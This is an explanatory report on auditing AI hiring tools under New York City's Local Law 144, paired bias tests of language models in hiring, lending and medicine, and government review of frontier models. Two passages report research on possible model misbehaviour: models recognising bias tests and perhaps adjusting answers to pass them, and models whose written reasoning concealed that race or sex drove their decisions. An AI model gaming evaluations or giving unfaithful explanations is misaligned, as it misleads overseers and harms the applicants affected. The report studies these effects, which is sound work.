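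Missing data can make a ratio almost meaningless. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but also scores 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 are women, the possible range for women's selection rate is:

lowest rate = 45 ÷ (100 + 50) = 30%

highest rate = (45 + 50) ÷ (100 + 50) = 63%

The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

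The city prohibits auditors from filling this gap by inferring race or sex, as the monitor at Upstart did for race. Some interviewees said auditors infer them anyway, often from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

The data problem may get worse. The city takes its race and sex categories from the federal workforce report that the EEOC voted to abolish in December 2026, so it may have to write its own list. Employers that no longer need those categories for the federal report may also collect less data.

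Some audits weren't based on real applicants. An auditor may use "test data" if there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make almost any tool look fair. Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from many of a vendor's customers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

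Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues studied were below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their audits had at least one ratio below that level. These results can be consistent because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios. If each had a 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all audits would include at least one. The low share of ratios below 0.8 could mean that most tools have only small disparities, or that employers publish mainly favorable audits. The interviews support the second explanation, since auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer also removed a report with low ratios from its website before the Cornell study began.

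### What the city changed

The city's enforcement agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a consulting firm that conducts bias audits, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement, but law firms also expect it. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) counts 13 recommendations and reports that they push the agency to look for violations instead of waiting for complaints.

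The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which could show whether an employer that posted no audit is using a covered tool. In the fall, Levine outlined a strategy for regulating AI that emphasizes enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)).

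These changes should make Local Law 144 harder to ignore, but they don't change what an audit measures. It is unclear whether they have led to any penalties. Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published their study in 2025.

### A first step or false assurance

Supporters of the law mostly defend it as an experiment. One auditor compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but improves the later ones. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on both the Cornell study and the interviews, made a similar point in NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024): "We now know more of the failure points." Some employers also changed their practices. One told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, and an auditor said the process had led clients to document their AI systems in one place. But it isn't clear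 that applicants gain when an employer gives up software, because the people who replace it may be more biased and don't have to be audited.

Critics worry that the audits make biased tools look safe. The ACLU of Florida objects to news coverage suggesting that employers must "prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist", because the audits don't fully evaluate bias. Some vendors have made similar claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

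The critics are right about what the audits can show, but employers are probably more at risk of being misled than job seekers. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and usually found nothing, so few applicants will read an audit. An employer choosing a vendor is much more likely to see one and take it as proof that the tool is fair. The defense of the law as a first step is convincing only if later laws fix its known faults instead of copying them.

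### Design choices for audits of foundation models

A government that required outside audits of foundation models would first have to decide who must get one. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That definition would work well for an employer's ranking tool, but the language model behind the tool has no applicants of its own and therefore no selection rates. An auditor could run the model on a standard set of résumés and instructions, but the results would only partly predict how it behaves under a particular employer's instructions. A mandate would therefore need separate tests for developers and deployers. It could also require every large employer to file a statement each year, even if only to declare that it uses no such tool, so that failing to file would itself be a violation.

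The law would also have to guarantee auditors access to data. New York made employers responsible for the audits, and auditors struggled to get data from vendors, who cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A better law would require the developer to cooperate. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they choose through a connection to the developer's system, without seeing the model's parameters. Auditors can already test an open-weight model without permission, but they still need the deployer's records to find out what happened to real people.

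The law should also specify which data the auditor uses. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". An auditor who can choose the best month of data could also report a high ratio that was due to chance, as a lender can by choosing the best of many models.

It is hard for auditors to be independent when the client chooses and pays them. New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the outcome, but some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, and some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited. American law prohibits financial auditors from selling many such services to the same client. Some interviewees argued that working closely with a client gives them better data. That is a good reason to let a firm help a client prepare for an audit, but not to let the same firm do the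 audit. Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study of pollution audits in India by Duflo and others, which found that auditors reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. A regulator could do the same for hiring tools, but this would be harder for the largest AI models because few outside firms have the expertise to audit them.

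Without a threshold, a bad result has no consequences under the audit law itself, but a threshold would give companies a reason to manipulate their results. Wright and colleagues would accept even an arbitrary minimum ratio. A sensible compromise would be for a low ratio to trigger an investigation and a search for alternatives, as it did at Upstart, instead of an automatic ban. The regulator could also require the whole range of ratios that are plausible given the missing data to be above the threshold. The employer with the ratio of 0.90 and 50 unknown applicants would then fail, giving it a reason to collect better data. For most other risks of foundation models, regulators have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule to start from.

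Finally, people have to be able to find the audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them and found that some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones. They recommend a public repository run by the enforcing agency, a standard format that computers can read, and a version number for every tool. The version number is especially important for language models, because vendors may replace them several times between annual audits. Each audit should therefore expire when the model changes substantially. To reduce the legal risk of publishing an honest audit, lawmakers could also bar plaintiffs for a limited time from using a published audit as evidence against an employer that is fixing the problem. Plaintiffs could still demand the underlying hiring data. Congress would have to provide this protection in federal court, because New York City couldn't.

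## Paired tests of language models in hiring, lending and medicine

New York's audits compare the results of real applicants, so a low ratio could mean that a tool is biased or that the groups had different qualifications. A paired test can distinguish between these explanations. The tester gives the tool two files that are identical except for a signal of race, sex or another characteristic, and checks whether the results differ.

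Paired testing comes from a field experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, giving some applicants names common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. A 2022 experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

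Language models are easier to test this way than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, but a researcher can send a model each version in a separate request, with no record of the other.

### How to build a paired test

A paired test starts with a set of base files. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and interview transcripts. They removed names, pronouns, colleges and details such as a mention of a husband. They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, using names that strongly signal a group. They chose the college in each version at random from three similar Texas universities, so it carried no information about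 race.

They also asked each model to state the race and sex of the applicants, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, a tester who found no difference between groups couldn't rule out that the model had failed to detect the applicants' race or sex.

For the employer's ranking tool, a pair of prompts might look like this:

> You are screening applicants for a customer-service job. Emily Baker has worked in a call center for four years and has a two-year college degree. Should we interview her? Answer yes or no.

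> You are screening applicants for a customer-service job. Lakisha Jones has worked in a call center for four years and has a two-year college degree. Should we interview her? Answer yes or no.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so a tester needs more than one answer to each. Suppose a model would recommend interviewing Emily 60% of the time and Lakisha 50% of the time. If the tester ran each prompt once, there would be a 30% chance that only Emily got an interview and a 20% chance that only Lakisha did. The second result would wrongly suggest that the model favors Lakisha. The tester can instead run each prompt many times and compare the distributions of answers, as in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. This can reveal differences that approval rates don't show. For example, a model might approve half the applicants in both groups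 but deny 20% of one group and 30% of the other, referring the rest to a loan officer.

Many researchers instead set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This makes the answers nearly repeatable but can hide a bias too small to change the decision. If changing the name on an application lowers the probability of approval from 90% to 70%, the model will still approve both versions at temperature zero. To avoid this problem, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) records both the model's decision on a mortgage and how strongly it favors approval over denial.

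The last step is to calculate the gap and its margin of error. Gao and colleagues showed each model 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave both profiles the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It chose only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Each job posting appeared in four pairs, and answers about the same posting tend to be similar, so the researchers recalculated the gap on 2,000 random samples of whole postings. This gave a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.4 points. As in other hiring statistics, rerunning a few files many times does not replace testing more files.

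### Hiring

Most of the well-known studies tested models from before 2025, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. The researchers added names to 554 résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. Over more than three million comparisons, the models significantly favored White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, and they never favored Black men over White men.

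These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show how large the typical gap was. They also depend on which names the researchers chose. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was, which would still put applicants with unusual names at a disadvantage.

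Gaebler and colleagues found differences in the other direction when they had eight models rate teaching applicants from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

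In one of two 2026 studies of newer models, Gao and colleagues asked 14 models for a yes-or-no decision on whether to give an applicant a first interview. Only GPT-3.5, from 2023, significantly favored White names, and it also favored men. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black names, by as much as 3 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Among the models from 2025 and 2026, the largest gap was 1.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex. A preference for Black or female applicants is also a legal problem, because Title VII protects White and male applicants too.

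Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and emergency triage, and used names to signal race and sex. After correcting for multiple testing, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points, and the data made a gap above about half a point implausible.

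This is good evidence that the simplest form of name bias is now small in leading models. However, the study used only 12 base files in each field. If most of those applicants were clearly strong or clearly weak, changing the name would rarely have changed the decision. The prompts were also much shorter than a real employer's, a difference that affects the results.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models short prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. When the prompts included text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The largest gap averaged over four anti-bias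 instructions was about 12 points, and the largest for any single combination of model, details and instruction was 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex. The researchers closely examined the explanations for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the group signal changed, and none acknowledged the signal. A recruiter who checked for bias by reading the explanations would have missed it.

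### Lending

In lending, several studies found bias against Black applicants. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. When the application included the applicant's race, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were larger for riskier borrowers. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654, the extra interest on a $334,000 loan would be about $35,700 over 30 years. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

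A lender wouldn't normally put race in the file, so the results for less direct signals are more realistic. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compared them in slides with the same title:

| Signal of race | Approval gap | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with a large or small Black population | None detectable | 0.06 points |

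Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates on the real loans, so the researchers argue that the higher interest rates recommended for Black borrowers didn't reflect higher risk. This evidence is limited because the sample had only 1,000 loans, few of them to Black borrowers. The average delinquency rate was about 10%, and the true rate for Black borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than the rate for white borrowers. The model's recommendations are better evidence. On the same loans, once the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and loan size, the racial gap in recommended interest rates was close to zero when the prompt left out race and about 0.43 percentage points when it included race.

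*Hidden in the Reasons* (November 2026) used neighborhoods to signal race and found much larger gaps. In 267,936 evaluations of real mortgage applications, three of four small open-weight models denied applications from minority neighborhoods significantly more often than financially identical ones from White neighborhoods. The largest gap was 20.6 points. At least three of the models date from 2024, but a lender could still be running a downloaded copy of one. A neighborhood may also suggest something about a property's future value, so race may not explain all of these gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in lending with newer models, but they tested names rather than neighborhoods.

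### Medicine

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had 24 versions. In 23 of them, the case described the patient's race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation, and the other version gave none of these details. For each version, the models judged how urgent the case was, what tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment, which produced 432,000 answers in total.

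The differences were much larger for some questions than for others. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the case labeled the patient as unhoused than when it had no label. Only two models showed significant differences on urgency, of about 3%. Qwen-2-72B scored 7% higher on recommended testing for high-income patients, and the models as a group tended to recommend fewer tests for low-income patients. A larger version of the study, published in 2025, used 1,000 cases, half of which were real, according to TechTarget. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the larger study found biased patterns in all nine models.

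Medical results are harder to interpret than hiring results because a patient's circumstances can be relevant to care. A good doctor might ask an unhoused patient more questions about mental health, but the label "unhoused" alone is a poor reason to recommend a mental health assessment to someone with a broken wrist. The income result is harder to defend, since a patient's income has very little bearing on whether an injury needs a CT scan.

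There is little evidence on whether current models have the same biases. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* changed the demographic labels on real, anonymized case reports and found significant shifts in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but that model is from 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran's triage test used newer models and found no significant differences, but it signaled only race and sex, so it didn't retest the effects of housing, income or sexual orientation. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the patient's description and the amount of clinical detail in 100 invented cases. More tests of this kind would help, because a model may rely less on a demographic label when it has more medical facts.

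### Why the results conflict

The direction of bias seems to depend on the task. Gaebler and colleagues, who studied hiring, and Bowen and colleagues, who studied mortgage lending, tested the same version of GPT-4. It recommended worse terms for Black mortgage applicants, while the models in the hiring study generally rated Black teachers higher than white ones. Passing a bias test in hiring would therefore show little about whether a model is biased in lending.

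Results can also depend on how researchers ask the question. GPT-3.5 favored White names when Gao and colleagues asked for yes-or-no decisions on short profiles, but gave higher ratings to minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues supplied full applications. The studies may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, which could also explain the difference. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it.

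The researchers found that candidates listed first in a group of four ranked about 0.11 places higher, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or sex. A tester who always listed the White applicant first could mistake this for racial bias. The researchers also nearly mistook a difference in the strength of applications for racial bias. When they reworded the instructions, the ratings of Black applicants seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to White applicants, but the Black names had appeared on weaker applications. When the applications were the same, the difference was 0.01.

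The choice of comparison file can also affect the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that signaled race through names with the same résumés without names. One model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A tester who compared only the résumé with a Black-sounding name to the nameless one would have reported racial bias, even though adding any of the names lowered the score.

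A more worrying explanation is that developers have trained models to behave well on familiar bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked what they were for. When the candidates had identical qualifications, the models' answers described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of different quality, the figure fell to 2%. The models also ranked identical candidates as tied every time. This is weak evidence that they were adjusting their answers to pass the test, because a tie is the correct answer for identical candidates and the models did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby.

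Evidence on whether disguised tests reveal more bias is mixed. Lukk found disparities several times larger when the test was disguised, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant disparities in their disguised rankings. Karvonen and Marks' results are consistent with models showing less bias when they recognize a test, since bias appeared once added details made the prompts look less like a standard test. But those details also changed the task, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had recognized the simpler tests. Either way, an employer should run paired tests with the exact prompt it plans to use, including the company description.

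### What a paired test misses

A paired test comes close to measuring disparate treatment because only the group signal differs between the files, which makes it more useful now that the federal government has retreated from disparate impact. An employer or lender also can't attribute a gap in the results to differences in applicants' qualifications.

The same feature makes paired tests miss disparate impact. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year and recommends interviews for half of the rest. If 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have had such a break, the model recommends 45 men and 35 women. The adverse impact ratio is 0.78, but a paired test finds no bias because changing the name on any résumé makes no difference to the recommendation.

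Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the teaching applications, and the adverse impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining clues. A paired test that changed only names would not detect a bias that worked through those clues, so an employer also needs to calculate selection rates for real applicants.

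Paired tests of a model also leave out the person who uses its output. If a model recommends candidates from one group at a rate 3 percentage points higher than another, and recruiters follow it half the time and otherwise treat everyone equally, the final gap is 1.5 points. Recruiters with their own biases could widen, cancel or reverse that gap. An employer could measure the final gap by giving recruiters test files together with the model's recommendations. It couldn't show the same recruiter both versions of a file, so it would have to assign the versions at random, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with the résumés they sent to employers.

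### Fixes and how well they work

The simplest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each question. The approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by 60%. This approach has worked much less well with other prompts and models.

| Fix | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence against bias | GPT-4 Turbo, mortgages with race stated | Approval gap fell from 8.5 points to zero; rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points |
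| Four longer anti-bias instructions | Open-weight models, short hiring prompts | Average racial gaps below 2 points |
| The same four instructions | The same models, with company details added | Average racial gaps of up to 11 points |
| Anti-bias instructions | Small open-weight models, mortgages with neighborhood changed | No consistent reduction; some gaps grew |
| Editing the model's internal representations | Open-weight models, realistic hiring prompts | Gaps usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 |

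In *Hidden in the Reasons*, the anti-bias instructions also widened the racial difference in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for denying a loan. "Other" is harder for a rejected borrower to dispute than a claim about income or debt. A lender that checked only approval rates could miss this side effect.

Removing the group signal is another simple fix. Bowen and colleagues' results without race suggest that this works well when the signal is a stated race, but it works less well when a résumé contains many other clues to the applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks took names off résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models favored applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An employer could delete colleges too, but would lose information it may legitimately want.

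Karvonen and Marks' own fix changes the model instead of the prompt. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts about Black people and over prompts about White people, and used the difference to define a direction associated with race. They then moved every new file to the midpoint along that direction:

new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

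If White applicants averaged 4 along this direction and Black applicants averaged 2, the edit would put every file at 3. The researchers did the same for sex. They learned both directions from simple invented prompts, yet the edit also worked on real résumés and greatly reduced the bias caused by the colleges listed on them. This makes the edit more convincing than a prompt that works only in the test it was written for.

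The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, so the method might work less well for age or disability. It wouldn't help women whom a model rejects for career breaks, because the breaks would still be in their files.

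This edit requires access to a model's internals, so a company running an open-weight copy could make it, but an employer that rents a model would have to ask the developer. Until the developer agrees, the employer can rerun the paired test with its own prompt after each update and stop using the ranking if a gap appears.

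## Government review of frontier models

Paired tests and bias audits examine how a model performs a particular task. Governments have also begun to review the most capable models, known as frontier models, before their public release. These reviews focus mostly on national security and barely cover discrimination. They are voluntary in the United States, where the government had not published its rules by mid-October 2026. The European Union has published its rules and can fine developers that break them.

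### The June 2026 order

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. National security agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

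Suppose the developer of the language model in the running example takes part, and the testers find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems. The testers can warn the developer, and grid operators who are trusted partners can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get access to it. But the order gives the government no power to block the model's release. The testers would also learn nothing about how the model ranks job applicants or summarizes patients' records.

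As in an FDA review, the government examines the product before the public gets it. However, a device maker needs the FDA's permission to sell, while an AI developer can legally ignore the testers' findings.

Some observers doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed this as an open question in July, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to cooperate. But this pressure is a poor substitute for a legal power because it works best on companies that do a lot of business with the government. It also leaves a company that thinks the government has treated it unfairly with no formal decision to appeal.

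The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The FDA combines the same two roles, but it publishes its guidance, consults outside advisers in public and lets companies appeal. Secrecy therefore seems to be the bigger problem. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones the federation names, and one of them works mainly for the NSA. They could probably catch a technical error but would find it harder to contradict their sponsor.

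### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finished in early August. An official confirmed this on August 3 but did not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House then previewed the framework for selected technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out.

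In September more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. They wrote that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process", in a letter quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Conner wrote on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. It is not clear whether the White House has released it since.

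The groups argue that secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies. A large developer that has seen the framework can plan its release around a 30-day review, while a startup that hasn't seen it doesn't know whether to expect a review. If the startup has enough cash for six months, an unexpected month of waiting would use up a sixth of it. The harm may be small if the cyber threshold is so high that only a few large companies reach it, but outsiders can't check this because the threshold is classified.

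The best argument for secrecy is that developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but a weak reason to hide how a developer enters the review, how long each step takes, who sees the model and what happens if the developer disagrees with the result. Bank supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential but publish their examination manuals, and the White House could do much the same.

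### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals, including one OpenAI published in June, would go further than the order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's plan, like the order, would not let government testers block a release, and that the value of their testing would depend on how well the government staffed it.

In September, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe AI models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If Congress passed it, the federal test would matter far more, because states could no longer make up for its gaps.

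A House bill relies on outside auditors instead. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the government would license independent verification organizations, and every very large frontier developer would have to retain one to assess its safeguards continuously. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1,500 under New York City's hiring law.

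Brundage (2026) observes in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Better auditing would help, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, those verifiers will have the same reason to please their clients as New York's bias auditors do. Licensing verifiers helps only if the government is willing to revoke the license of one that approves everything.

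The administration has its own coordinating body, the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. A Democratic and a Republican senator urged it to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety as well as cyber threats, in a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

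### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. Most of the leading American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

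Under that chapter, a developer must set risk tiers in advance for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the developer's models can already do. The developer also states which safeguards each tier requires and leaves a margin for error.

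In an invented example, a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can break into 20% of simulated company networks. Its new model breaks into 8 of 50, or 16%. With so few networks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 29%, so the developer should either test more networks or apply the stronger safeguards now. If the developer had chosen the limit after seeing the result, it could have picked 25% and declared the model safe.

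These tiers resemble the FDA's risk classes, except that each AI developer writes its own. A developer could set its tiers too high, and a document that follows the Code's outline may still offer little protection. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example company framework based mainly on the Code and warned that it did not believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels.

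The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The second exception is much like the FDA's 510(k) route and could lead to the same slow drift.

Under the Code, a developer must submit its first report on a serious incident within 2 days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to someone's health. American medical device makers usually have 30 days to report a death. The Code's deadlines are strict, but finding out about an incident is harder than reporting it on time. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model may never connect a patient's death to a bad summary the model wrote, or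 may not tell the developer if it does.

The Code comes closest to banking practice in its rules on responsibility within the company. Senior managers are responsible for the risks from their own work, such as research or a product. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and an internal auditor or similar person checks that the system works. A committee of the board oversees everyone. This is essentially the three lines of defence that financial firms use, and developers can adopt it without solving any of the scientific problems of testing.

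### Enforcement and delay in Europe

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers yet.

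Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's premarket approval. The Commission's power to recall a model is still much stronger than anything in the American order, though a recall works less well for a model that people have already downloaded.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A deal that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 moves that date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies had complained, fairly, that the technical standards they needed were not ready. But the delay means that for more than a year the EU can act against the developer of a language model under the Act, while an employer that uses the model to rank applicants has no high-risk duties under it.

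### Examiners inside AI companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November, proposes much closer supervision. It has no legal force, names no author or sponsor, and reads more like a political platform than a draft law.

The document proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would require safeguards at each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil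 liability.

The hazard scale would fix a weakness of the European Code, because developers could no longer write their own tiers. But the document is vague about what happens when a company disagrees with its examiners. It describes penalties only for defense AI, and it doesn't specify whether examiners could stop a company from releasing a commercial model. If they couldn't, a developer could let the examiners see everything and then release the model over their objections.

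The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has made a separate, more detailed proposal. *The Frontier Scenario* uses a fictional company, Unicorn AI, to illustrate the AI governance blueprint that the group published in August 2026. The company knows the law covers it because it has passed published limits on computing power and spending. It files a safety framework, which the regulator must approve. Ten to twelve examiners then work inside the company, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. They can read internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but they don't approve research or make product decisions.

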